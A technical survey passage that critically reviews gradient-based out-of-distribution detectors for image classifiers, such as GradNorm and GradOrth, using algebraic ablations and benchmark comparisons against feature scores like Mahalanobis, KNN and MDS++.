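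GradOrth's results show how poorly a gradient score can also transfer. On a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Behpour and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 18.57% and an AUROC of 96.31, compared with 87.43% and 55.47 for Mahalanobis. (The four published FPR95s average 18.9%.) The next-best method, at 22.73%, was ASH, an output score that removes most of a late layer's activations before computing the logits. On MobileNetV2, GradOrth had an FPR95 of 27.65%, compared with 63.60% for Mahalanobis and 31.64% for the next-best method.

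When Seleznova and colleagues ran GradOrth on their ResNetV2-50 trained on ImageNet, its AUROC was only 60.36 and its FPR95 was 91.56%. Its AUROC was also low on both CIFAR-100 networks, at 63.74 and 70.51. The cause could be the networks, the implementation or both. The original result is hard to rely on until someone explains the 36-point drop between two ResNets of the same depth.

In its inventors' tests, GradOrth also did worse than Mahalanobis on several datasets despite having a better average. On a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, GradOrth had an average FPR95 of 33.35%, compared with 55.37% for Mahalanobis, but Mahalanobis did better on three of the six OOD datasets. On one version of LSUN, Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 23.07%, compared with 48.09% for GradOrth. Mahalanobis's average was worse because of a few very poor results, including 92.66% on Places.

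Behpour and colleagues also compared the last layer with an average over all layers. Using all layers raised FPR95 from 18.57% to 20.35% on ResNet-50 and by 0.8 to 1.5 points in the other three tests. Adding the earlier layers made detection worse, as it did in GradNorm, but by far less.

### Gradients that do not involve the parameters

Some detectors with "gradient" in their name never differentiate with respect to the network's parameters. ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023), in *GROOD*, add an artificial OOD prototype q to the average penultimate feature of each class. To construct it, they create synthetic OOD data by interpolating between hidden representations of training images. A softmax over the negative distances from an image's feature vector z to all these points gives a probability p_q(z) for the OOD prototype. They then pretend that the image belongs to a known class and differentiate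 the cross-entropy with respect to q:

∇ = p_q(z) · (z − q) / ‖z − q‖.

The length of this gradient is the OOD probability, and its direction shows where the image lies relative to q. The final score is the distance to the nearest gradient of a training image.

Suppose two classes have their means at (0, 0) and (8, 0), and the prototype q is at (4, 4). An image at (1, 0) has an OOD probability of about 0.02, so its gradient is tiny. An image at (4, 2) is closest to q and has a probability of 0.86, which puts its gradient far from those of ordinary training images. An image at (20, 0) is far from both classes and q, but it is closer to the second class than to q, so its probability is only about 0.01 and the detector is likely to accept it. The method therefore depends on where the prototype lies. ElAraby and colleagues found that an idealised prototype improved detection considerably.

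The formula contains only z, the class averages and q, so GROOD is a feature score by the usual definition, although its inventors derive it from a gradient. They report that it beat established baselines, particularly on ImageNet-1K, and that it works on both ResNets and vision transformers. These results support using distances in feature space this way, but they are not evidence that parameter gradients contain information that the features lack.

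*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) uses gradients to edit the features. It starts from the observation that the directions that would strengthen the predicted class are fairly consistent around an ID image but disorganised around an OOD image. The method suppresses the feature coordinates that, according to these gradients, inflate the confidence, so an OOD image should lose more confidence than an ID image. To avoid running the network again, it approximates the new logits to first order, as the old logits plus the gradient times the change in the features. The decision depends on the edited output, so a good result would show that gradients can be used to locate misleading features, but not that the gradient itself is a better score.

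### Who compared what with what

The table covers the methods that differentiate with respect to the network's parameters. "Distance baselines" are feature scores such as Mahalanobis and KNN. The term excludes ReAct, ASH and DICE, which modify the features or weights but still compute their scores from the network's output.

| Source | Parameters used | Networks | Distance baselines | Outcome against them |
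|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Last layer | ResNetv2-101, DenseNet-121, ResNet-20 | Mahalanobis | Better average in all four tests |
| Lee and colleagues (2022) | All layers, norms only | ResNet-18, DenseNet | Mahalanobis | Higher AUROC in 8 of 12 pairings, one tie |
| Behpour and colleagues | Last layer | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-101 | Mahalanobis | Better average in all four tests |
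| Wu and colleagues | All layers | Three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet; four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 | KNN, with Mahalanobis on some networks | KNN improved on gradients; Mahalanobis worsened |
| Seleznova and colleagues | Last hidden layer | ResNets, with and without extra pretraining | Mahalanobis, KNN | Higher AUROC on all four networks tabulated above; higher FPR95 than Mahalanobis on one |

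These papers give good evidence that gradient scores beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on convolutional networks trained only on their own ID dataset, since several groups found this with different scores and networks. But the Mahalanobis distance often performed so poorly that the energy score beat it too.

The evidence that gradient scores beat current feature scores is much weaker. None of the five papers compared its method with the relative Mahalanobis distance or with MDS++, which normalises the features first. MDS++ appeared only in 2025, so most of the papers could not have included it, but any claim that gradient scores are better has to be judged against the feature scores available now. Only Wu and colleagues compared their method with ViM, which combines a feature residual with the energy, and they did so in a side comparison on one ResNet for each ID dataset. They report that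 their method clearly beat ViM on ImageNet and roughly matched it on CIFAR-10.

The largest gap in these experiments is their coverage of transformers. The only transformer tested was Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/16. KNN was its only distance baseline, and gradients barely improved KNN's AUROC. Feature scores often work well on pretrained transformers, so the results from convolutional networks may not apply to them.

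The near-OOD evidence is also weak. Most of the OOD datasets were scenes, textures or digits. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib's gradient detector did worse than Mahalanobis on both networks, and Wu and colleagues' gradient detector beat KNN by only 0.26 points of AUROC.

Wu and colleagues also compared gradients from the whole network with features from only its penultimate layer. A feature score that used every layer might have narrowed the gap.

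## Ablations: whether the gradient itself carries the signal

A gradient score can beat a feature score for reasons that have little to do with gradients. For GradNorm, we can use algebra to partly answer whether the gradient matters, because the norm of its last-layer gradient is the product of two numbers already available from an ordinary forward pass.

### Splitting GradNorm into two factors

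GradNorm's loss D is the divergence between the uniform distribution and the softmax output. With W_ci for the last-layer weight from feature i to class c and T for the softmax temperature, each entry of the gradient is one feature times one output error:

∂D/∂W_ci = zᵢ (p_c − 1/C) / T.

Adding up the absolute values of all these products gives the same result as multiplying two separate sums:

S(x) = (1/T) · Σᵢ |zᵢ| · Σ_c |p_c − 1/C| = U · V / T.

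The feature factor U is the L1 norm of the feature vector. The output factor V measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, identify V as twice the total variation distance between the predicted and uniform distributions. Both U and V can be computed without backpropagation.

The table works this out for three images and four classes, with T = 1.

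| Image | Probabilities | U | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 10 | 1.44 | 14.4 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 6 | 1.44 | 8.64 |

For image A, V is 0.72 + 3 × 0.24 = 1.44. Image C has the same probabilities, so no score based only on probabilities can separate it from A. GradNorm ranks C lower because its features are smaller, which helps if C is an OOD image that the classifier labels confidently. But large features can also make the score misleading. If image B had a feature norm of 40, it would score 16 and rank as the most familiar of the three, even though its prediction is uncertain.

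The same split works for norms of other orders, including L2, with both factors using that order. Changing the order therefore changes both factors at once. GradNorm did much worse with L2 than with L1, but the experiment could not show which factor was responsible.

### Each factor on its own

Huang and colleagues derived this identity themselves and tested the two factors separately on their ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for each OOD dataset, with the average FPR95 in the last column.

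| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature factor U | 74.33 | 78.74 | 72.75 | 72.77 | 74.65 | 71.00 |
| Output factor V | 88.45 | 83.13 | 78.98 | 76.06 | 81.66 | 73.18 |
| GradNorm, U · V | 90.33 | 89.03 | 84.82 | 81.07 | 86.31 | 54.70 |

The product of U and V beat both factors on every dataset. V alone is an ordinary output score, slightly weaker than the energy score on the same network (82.74). U had a lower AUROC than V on every dataset but a better FPR95 on SUN and Textures, which suggests that the two factors detect different images.

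Varying the temperature confirms the split. At a very low temperature, the softmax gives almost all the probability to the top class, so V is nearly the same for every image and only U can affect the ranking. At T = 1/16, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 74.74 and an FPR95 of 70.95%, almost exactly the results for U alone. At a very high temperature, V approaches a multiple of the spread of the logits around their mean, and at T = 1,024 the AUROC was 76.75. The default T = 1 was best on average, although T = 2 did better on both scene datasets.

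Huang and colleagues also tried the divergence D itself as a score. GradNorm did clearly better, which they took as evidence for "the superiority of gradient space". But D depends only on the output, while GradNorm also includes the size of the features, U. The experiment therefore shows that U helps on this network, which the table above already showed without using any gradient.

### Output scores with and without the feature norm

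If GradNorm is just U times V, a researcher can drop U or replace V with another output score, and Igoe and colleagues did both. For their small experiments, they took ready-made classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They used each dataset in turn as ID data and the other two as OOD data, giving six pairs. For ImageNet, they used the same type of network and the same four OOD datasets as Huang and colleagues. The table gives average AUROCs.

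| Output score | Small pairs, alone | Small pairs, times U | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform, V | 0.935 | 0.906 (GradNorm) | 0.816 | 0.864 (GradNorm) |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.792 | 0.821 |
| Negative energy | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.933 | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.748 |

On the six small pairs, all four output scores did better on average without the feature norm. Multiplying V by the feature norm U lowered the AUROC on five pairs and raised it only on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, from 0.948 to 0.995. The average gap of 0.029 between V and GradNorm is small next to GradNorm's range across pairs, from 0.735 to 0.995. V also barely beat the maximum softmax probability, the oldest baseline. The test was also easy, because none of the six pairs is near-OOD.

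On ImageNet, three of the four output scores improved when multiplied by the feature norm, U. The negative energy times U reached 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm, and beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets, by between 0.006 (Textures) and 0.023 (Places). This is the strongest evidence against GradNorm's particular loss, although it comes from a single network.

Igoe and colleagues suggest that the output alone is less reliable in large networks because they tend to be overconfident. Their two settings also differ in image size, number of classes and architecture, so the experiment can't show which of these makes the feature norm useful.

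Because GradNorm depends on U, its advantage may not carry over to another architecture. If every feature vector had the same L1 norm, GradNorm would rank images exactly as V does. U helps only when ID images tend to have larger features than OOD images. This is compatible with Müller and Hein's success in removing feature length from the Mahalanobis distance, because a longer feature vector makes an image score as more OOD under Mahalanobis but more ID under GradNorm.

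Igoe and colleagues then tested all 48 combinations of 12 feature-norm orders and four output scores. The best combination multiplied the norm of order 0.3 by the negative energy and had an average AUROC of 0.917 on ImageNet. A low order gives more weight to how many features are active and less to a few very large ones. They acknowledge that they chose this combination on the test data, so 0.917 is probably too optimistic. The 0.879 for the ordinary L1 norm is safer to compare with GradNorm.

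### ExGrad and other gradient norms

GradNorm's uniform target is only one way to supply the missing label. Igoe and colleagues proposed ExGrad, which computes the gradient norm for each possible label and averages the norms using the classifier's own probabilities. If the label is k, the last-layer errors are 1 − p_k for class k and −p_c for every other class c. Their absolute values sum to 2(1 − p_k), so the last-layer version is

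ExGrad(x) = (2/T) · U · Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k).

A high value now suggests OOD data. In the four-class example, image A gets 1.18 and image B gets 8.4. This score also needs only the features and the probabilities.

If familiar images have larger features and more confident predictions, ExGrad's two factors conflict, because larger features raise the score and confidence lowers it. ExGrad averaged 0.925 on the small pairs, better than GradNorm, but only 0.694 on ImageNet, where its output factor alone reached 0.799. The conflict can't be the whole explanation. The sum of squared probabilities is this output factor with its direction reversed, so it should work with U, but the product of the two still reached only 0.748. Igoe and colleagues say the reason is unclear and suspect the large number of classes.

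They tested seven gradient norms on the small pairs, each with the last layer alone and with all layers. Using all layers lowered the average AUROC for four of them, including GradNorm, and raised it by at most 0.011 for the other three. Huang and colleagues had found a similar result in their layer ablation on ImageNet.

One of the seven should not work at all. It averages the gradients over the classifier's own label probabilities before taking the norm, and that average is always zero:

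Σ_k p_k ∇ log p_k = Σ_k ∇p_k = ∇(1) = 0.

Yet its reported AUROC was 0.741 for the last layer and 0.725 for all layers. If Igoe and colleagues computed the average exactly, only rounding errors could have produced these values. If they sampled the labels, sampling noise could have. In either case, a gradient score can have an AUROC well above chance without this being evidence for the theory behind it.

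### Do unfamiliar images demand new features?

A popular explanation for why gradient scores work is that a network lacks the features to represent an unfamiliar image, so learning the image would require large changes throughout the network. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis and trace it to work by Lee and AlRegib. They object that matching one image to a uniform label doesn't require new features. The network only has to change its output for that image, and the loss doesn't penalize it for making its other predictions worse.

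They designed BatchGrad to remove this loophole. It adds one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss, so that a good fit has to preserve the existing classes. With x_c for the training image of class c and Y for a label drawn from the prediction for x,

BatchGrad(x) = E_Y ‖ ∇ [ log p_Y(x) + Σ_c log p_c(x_c) ] ‖₁.

Gradients from the last layer alone detected unfamiliar images better than gradients from all layers, with an average AUROC of 0.925 compared with 0.787. If unfamiliar images required new features, gradients from all layers should have done better, because the last layer only combines existing features. Igoe and colleagues conclude that this hypothesis does not explain the success of gradient scores.

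The results for individual pairs weaken this conclusion. On the two pairs with CIFAR-10 as ID data, using all layers gave AUROCs at chance (0.505 and 0.502), while using only the last layer gave 0.920 and 0.921. On the other four pairs, the averages were 0.929 with all layers and 0.928 with the last layer. The whole deficit therefore comes from the CIFAR-10 network. The near-tie on the other pairs still does not show the advantage that the hypothesis predicts, but it is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the overall averages suggest.

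BatchGrad may also not measure what it was designed to. It uses both the gradient from the test image and the combined gradient from the training images. A well-trained network already fits its training images, so their combined gradient may be tiny, and BatchGrad then reduces to ExGrad. This seems to have happened in the last layer, where the AUROCs of the two scores never differed by more than 0.011.

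If G is instead larger than g_Y in every coordinate, the norm becomes

‖G + g_Y‖₁ = ‖G‖₁ + Σⱼ sign(Gⱼ) g_Y,ⱼ.

The last term averages to zero over the labels, for the same reason as in the score that should not work. Every test image then gets the same value, ‖G‖₁, and the AUROC is 0.5. A large G in the earlier layers could explain the failure on CIFAR-10, but Igoe and colleagues don't report the sizes of these gradients.

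A gradient describes the first small step of training, not the total change needed to learn an image while preserving everything else. A few layers can also dominate a single norm over all parameters. BatchGrad is good evidence against adding up raw gradients over a whole classifier, but it does not settle whether earlier layers contain useful information.

### Two readings of the same identity

Both groups accept that GradNorm equals U times V, but they disagree about what this implies. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gradient captures "joint information" from the features and the output, and that this explains why GradNorm beats scores that use only one of them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) repeats this interpretation. Igoe and colleagues conclude that combining U and V fully explains GradNorm's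 performance and that the gradient is unnecessary. They accept that gradients could contain other useful information, but doubt that the earlier methods extract any that couldn't be obtained more easily in other ways.

For last-layer norms, Igoe and colleagues are right that the gradient adds no information beyond the penultimate features, since it depends on the image only through them. The gradient was still useful for finding a score, because it led Huang and colleagues to multiply U by V, which worked well on ImageNet without tuning. But replacing V with the negative energy worked better on the same benchmark.

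That better product can also be written as a gradient norm. If the loss is half the squared energy, E²/2, at T = 1, its derivative with respect to W_ci is −E p_c zᵢ. The probabilities sum to one, so the L1 norm of this gradient is |E| · U. When the energy is negative, this is exactly the "gradient-free" score that beat GradNorm. Whether a last-layer score counts as a gradient score therefore depends partly on how one writes it, and one can infer little from the label about how well the score will detect OOD data.

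### Gradients that the objection does not reach

Using the gradient's direction does not by itself resolve the objection, because the direction of a last-layer gradient also depends only on the penultimate features. A forward pass provides both factors of the GradOrth score.

The default version of GradPCA probably belongs in the same group. Seleznova and colleagues say it uses the last hidden layer, but in their appendix they identify this layer with the classifier. The 78 MB of memory they report for CIFAR-100 also matches 100 vectors the size of the final linear layer. In their main experiments they differentiate the average logit, whose derivative with respect to W_ci is zᵢ/C for every class. If the default does use the classifier layer, the gradient would consist of C copies of the feature vector, scaled by 1/C. The share of its length in familiar directions would be the same as for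 the features, so default GradPCA would be a principal-component score on features.

In an earlier fully connected layer with input h and error signal δ, the L2 norm of the gradient still splits into ‖h‖ · ‖δ‖, but computing δ requires passing the output error back through the later layers. In a convolutional layer, the gradient sums products of inputs and error signals over many positions in the image, so its norm generally does not split. The algebra therefore doesn't show that the whole-network gradients of Wu and colleagues are unnecessary, and their KNN detector did better on those gradients than on penultimate features.

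More recently, Seleznova and colleagues tested earlier layers. They used a ResNetV2-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and ran GradPCA with its default parameters and with gradients from block 4, the last of the network's four groups of convolutional layers. The table gives averages over six OOD datasets.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| GradPCA, default layer | 95.96 | 20.15 |
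| GradPCA, block 4 | 98.00 | 10.43 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features | 98.43 | 8.40 |
| KNN, penultimate features | 98.95 | 4.85 |

Moving GradPCA to block 4 roughly halved its FPR95, though two ordinary feature scores still did better. Adding earlier layers had made GradNorm worse, so gradients from those layers may be more useful when the score measures their direction instead of their size. Another version of GradPCA, which finds its main directions from the gradients of individual images instead of class averages, had an FPR95 of 3.00% and beat KNN. How the directions are found may therefore matter as much as the choice of layer.

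Even the block 4 result does not isolate the gradient's contribution, because a feature score could be computed directly from that block's activations. A cleaner ablation would compute the same principal-component score on those activations and on the gradients of the same layers. If the gradients still did better, the likely reason would be the error signal from the backward pass.

The factorisation also does not apply to gradients with respect to the image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "GradNorm" for the norm of an image gradient, which is a different score from the one Huang and colleagues proposed under that name.

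The objection also does not automatically extend to generative models. Igoe and colleagues tested only classifiers, whereas the layer-wise score of Dauncey and colleagues differentiates a log-likelihood, so it has no softmax output or uniform target. The gradient can still be redundant in a simple generative model, as it was for the Gaussian whose only parameter is its mean. For a deep model, the corresponding ablation would replace each layer's gradient norm with the norm of that layer's activations and leave the rest of the detector unchanged. If detection stayed as good, the gradient would be unnecessary there too.

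## Independent benchmarks across architectures and kinds of image

Other researchers have since compared GradNorm with feature scores on networks and datasets its inventors did not choose. GradNorm is the only parameter-gradient score in these benchmarks, so the results do not cover GradPCA or the whole-network gradients of Wu and colleagues.

### OpenOOD and the failure on CIFAR-10

For the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran every post-hoc detector on the same trained networks. They trained a ResNet-18 three times each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K), and used a ready-made ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. They left out resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, two popular OOD sets, because the images contain artefacts that make detection trivial. Yixuan Li, one of GradNorm's inventors, is an author of OpenOOD, so the benchmark is not strictly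 independent. But Li also helped invent KNN, and there is no reason to suspect a bias against GradNorm.

The table gives AUROCs.

| ID data | OOD data | GradNorm | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 54.90 | 84.20 | 89.80 | 88.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 57.55 | 89.72 | 92.20 | 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 70.13 | 58.69 | 80.15 | 80.27 |
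| CIFAR-100 | Far | 69.14 | 69.39 | 82.92 | 77.76 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 72.75 | 61.93 | 82.57 | 83.34 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 84.26 | 74.72 | 88.06 | 90.13 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 72.96 | 55.44 | 76.99 | 76.02 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 90.25 | 74.25 | 86.38 | 85.23 |

On ImageNet-1K, the results support part of the inventors' claim. GradNorm beat the plain Mahalanobis distance by at least 16 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. GradNorm practically tied with KNN, which scored 71.10 on near-OOD and 90.18 on far-OOD data. The relative Mahalanobis distance beat GradNorm on near-OOD data but did worse on far-OOD data.

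On CIFAR-10, GradNorm was only slightly better than guessing, while KNN reached AUROCs of 90.64 and 92.96. Of the 20 post-hoc methods, only one did worse than GradNorm on near-OOD data. Huang and colleagues had reported an average AUROC of 93.12 for GradNorm on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20. Both groups tested on Textures and Places, so different OOD data are unlikely to explain the whole gap between their GradNorm results.

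The cause is probably GradNorm's feature factor U, the L1 norm of the feature vector. When a prediction among ten classes is confident, only the top class has a probability above 0.1, and the output factor V equals 2(p_max − 0.1). V therefore ranks confident images exactly as the maximum softmax probability does, and that score worked well on these networks. But V hardly varies among confident predictions, so small differences in U can decide the ranking. For example, an ID image with a top probability of 0.999 has V = 1.798, and an OOD image with 0.95 has V = 1.70, but the OOD image gets the higher GradNorm score if its U is 10% larger. This explanation is inferred from the formula, since Zhang and colleagues did not report the two factors separately.

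GradNorm improved relative to the maximum softmax probability as the number of classes grew. It trailed by 33 points on CIFAR-10, by 9 to 10 on CIFAR-100 and by 6 to 11 on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-1K it trailed by 3 points on near-OOD data and led by 5 on far-OOD data. The images and networks changed along with the number of classes, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of class count.

### Five networks in the CORE comparison

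The main OpenOOD results cover only ResNets. Yang and colleagues tested GradNorm and 15 other baselines on three convolutional networks and two transformers, using eight OOD datasets for each network. The table gives average AUROC and FPR95 in percent.

| Network | ID data | GradNorm | Mahalanobis | KNN | MDS++ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 66.3 / 89.7 | 81.5 / 71.9 | 81.1 / 71.0 | 80.3 / 76.5 |
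| WideResNet-40-2 | CIFAR-100 | 50.2 / 93.6 | 77.5 / 76.3 | 80.8 / 70.6 | 80.9 / 73.2 | 77.2 / 81.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 81.7 / 54.9 | 63.6 / 83.6 | 73.0 / 69.5 | 82.5 / 58.2 | 82.0 / 67.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 51.8 / 90.3 | 77.2 / 84.1 | 44.8 / 97.7 | 84.1 / 63.6 | 79.3 / 60.7 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-1K | 39.3 / 87.1 | 87.9 / 53.8 | 83.6 / 68.6 | 89.3 / 45.0 | 84.0 / 44.8 |

GradNorm had the lowest AUROC (58.7) and the highest FPR95 (80.6%) of all the methods, averaged over the five networks. It did well only on ResNet-50. On Swin-B, it performed below chance on seven of the eight OOD datasets. Reversing its sign there would raise the average AUROC to 60.7, still far below the energy score's.

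Whether a network is convolutional or a transformer does not fully explain the failures. GradNorm performed at chance overall on WideResNet, a convolutional network. Its AUROC was 83.8 against MNIST digits but 28.1 against LSUN scenes and 29.0 against iSUN, another scene dataset.

On ResNet-50, whether the gradient score GradNorm or the more recent feature score MDS++ does better depends on the OOD data. On the four datasets in Huang and colleagues' original test (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), GradNorm averaged 87.9 and MDS++ 85.1. On the other four, GradNorm averaged 75.5 and MDS++ 79.9, which put MDS++ slightly ahead across all eight. GradNorm did better on scenes, with 87.5 against 79.8 on SUN, while MDS++ did much better on Textures, with 98.6 against 87.9.

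KNN's poor result on ViT-B/16 mostly reflects the small feature bank. Yang and colleagues gave every method that needs training data about 1% of the ImageNet training set, or 13 images per class. With the full training set, KNN's AUROC rose from 44.8 to 77.8 on ViT-B/16, from 73.0 to 79.5 on ResNet-50 and from 83.6 to 85.9 on Swin-B. On both transformers, KNN did worse with 10% of the data than with 1%, falling to 37.0 on ViT-B/16. Yang and colleagues do not fully explain this drop. GradNorm needs no training images, so the size of the bank does not affect its results. It still beat KNN with the full bank by about two points on ResNet-50, but trailed it by 26 on ViT-B/16.

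MDS++ changed much less. With the full training set it reached 83.9 on ResNet-50, 84.8 on ViT-B/16 and 90.2 on Swin-B, so its lead over GradNorm does not depend on the small bank.

The small calibration set suits Yang and colleagues' own method, CORE, whose AUROC changed by at most 0.8 points between 1% and 100% of the data. This is a reason for caution about CORE's lead over other methods, but it matters less for the comparison of GradNorm with MDS++, because Yang and colleagues developed neither.

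### A vision transformer on which GradNorm did well

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (February 2026 version), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reported a more favourable result for GradNorm. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They also used several training methods, including some that teach a network to estimate its own confidence or to abstain.

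One benchmark groups its OOD datasets by measured distance instead of by judgement. It uses CLIP to turn each image into a feature vector, then uses four distances between each ID and OOD dataset to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. For CIFAR-10, Places and Textures are in the far group and SVHN is in the mid group, whereas OpenOOD counts SVHN as far-OOD.

On VGG-13, output scores such as energy and the maximum logit did well on near-OOD data. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features took over:

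- NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the similarity to stored training features.
- fDBD measures how far a feature vector lies from the classifier's decision boundaries.
- CTM takes the cosine between the feature vector and the closest class's weight vector.

But on the transformer, GradNorm was among the best scores on near, mid and far data. The other consistently strong score was a kernel version of the principal-component residual, which first applies a non-linear map to the features. GradNorm improved as the number of classes grew, which matches the pattern in OpenOOD.

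The evaluation used risk–coverage curves instead of AUROC. A detector accepts inputs one at a time, from the highest confidence score to the lowest. At each step, the selective risk is the share of accepted inputs on which the system fails. The generalised risk is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all inputs, accepted or not. AURC is the area under the selective-risk curve, and AUGRC is the area under the generalised-risk curve. Lower is better for both.

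Suppose a detector ranks five inputs as ID, ID, OOD, ID, OOD, from most to least trusted, and every accepted OOD input is a failure. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, AURC, is 0.197. The generalised risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and their average, AUGRC, is 0.16. If the first OOD input moves to the top of the ranking, AURC rises to 0.497 and AUGRC to 0.24. AURC rises more because it divides by the number of accepted inputs, which is small at the top of the ranking.

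Risk–coverage measures can also count misclassified ID images as failures, which would reward a detector for finding ordinary classification errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this by dropping misclassified ID images from the OOD comparison and testing misclassification detection separately. Simple softmax scores did best on the misclassification test for both networks. Dropping the errors probably makes output scores look better in the OOD comparison, because a misclassified ID image often has low confidence, like an OOD image.

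With the errors removed, AUGRC ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does. If π is the share of OOD inputs in a large test set without ties, then

AUGRC = π²/2 + π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

The first term comes from comparing OOD inputs with each other, and the second from OOD inputs that rank above ID inputs. For a given network and pair of datasets, π is fixed, so a higher AUROC always gives a lower AUGRC. The choice between these two metrics therefore cannot explain why GradNorm did well here and badly in CORE. AURC can rank detectors differently from AUROC and AUGRC.

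Raw values are not comparable across datasets because π differs between them, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the scores within each combination of ID dataset, OOD dataset, training method and metric. They used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than expected by chance. They then used pairwise Conover tests, with Holm's correction for the number of comparisons, to identify groups of scores that were statistically indistinguishable.

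The resulting top groups may look more certain than they are, because the tests treat correlated results as independent evidence. The same network contributes to many of the ranked combinations, and AURC and AUGRC use the same ordering of inputs. Ranks also discard the size of a difference, so a place in the top group doesn't show how accurate GradNorm was.

The transformer result is weaker evidence for gradient scores than it first appears, partly because the comparison did not include KNN, MDS++ or the relative Mahalanobis distance. MDS++ was the strongest feature score on average in CORE, and the relative Mahalanobis distance did well in OpenOOD.

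Second, the strongest version of GradNorm used training features. For each class, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed the mean feature vector μ and a matrix P of the main directions of variation. Before computing the score, they replaced an image's features z with

PPᵀ(z − μ) + μ,

using the μ and P of the predicted class. This projection particularly helped GradNorm on the transformer. Unlike the original, this version uses the same kind of class statistics as a feature score, and some of the gain may come from them.

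They offer neural collapse as an explanation. In a fully collapsed network, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, the class means are evenly spread, and the classifier's weights point in the same directions as the means. VGG-13 was close to this state on Tiny ImageNet, so distance to a class prototype was informative. The transformer was further from this state on every dataset, which may be why prototype scores did worse with the transformer.

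This fits the weakness of prototype scores better than it fits the strength of GradNorm. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that gradients capture the curvature of the decision regions, but a last-layer GradNorm is only the product of a feature norm and a distance from the uniform prediction. The two networks differed in pretraining as well as architecture, so the experiment can't show that transformers in general favour GradNorm.

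### More fine-tuned transformers, with and without corruption

A third comparison, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested GradNorm on two other fine-tuned transformers (ViT-Tiny and Swin-T, both tuned on CIFAR-100) and on two convolutional networks. The paper proposes another detector and shares all three of CORE's authors, so it is not an independent replication of CORE.

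Besides the usual clean images, they tested images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at the highest severity. They applied the same corruption to the ID and OOD images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five OOD datasets, first for clean images and then for corrupted ones.

| Network | ID data | GradNorm | KNN | MDS++ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-16GF (convolutional) | ImageNet-1K | 57.26 / 77.44 | 75.87 / 37.77 | 90.48 / 61.96 | 85.52 / 76.15 |
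| WideResNet-40-2 (convolutional) | CIFAR-100 | 43.62 / 50.74 | 81.16 / 65.35 | 75.52 / 63.34 | 76.79 / 64.31 |
| ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-100 | 75.24 / 58.42 | 79.58 / 56.81 | 87.12 / 66.25 | 84.83 / 61.20 |
| Swin-T | CIFAR-100 | 74.53 / 71.44 | 88.51 / 64.91 | 91.54 / 69.80 | 89.80 / 68.35 |

On clean images, GradNorm did worse than KNN, MDS++ and energy on all four networks. It did much better on the fine-tuned transformers than on WideResNet with the same ID and OOD datasets, which partly agrees with Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. But it still trailed MDS++ by 12 points on ViT-Tiny and 17 on Swin-T, so fine-tuning a transformer on a small dataset is not enough to make plain GradNorm competitive with a current feature score. Any of the class projection, the larger pretrained model or the missing baselines could explain Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's more favourable result.

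The ranking of methods changed on corrupted ImageNet images. GradNorm beat MDS++ by 15 points, and KNN fell well below chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that statistics from clean training images become misleading when the test images change. The features of a corrupted in-distribution image may lie far from all stored training features, so a distance score rejects the image even though its class was in the training data.

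This is an advantage for GradNorm, but it doesn't come from the gradient. Energy, an output score that also needs no training statistics, was only 1.3 points behind, and ODIN, another output score, beat GradNorm with 80.01. The advantage also varied with the network. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, GradNorm beat MDS++ by less than two points on Swin-T and did worse than MDS++ on the other two networks.

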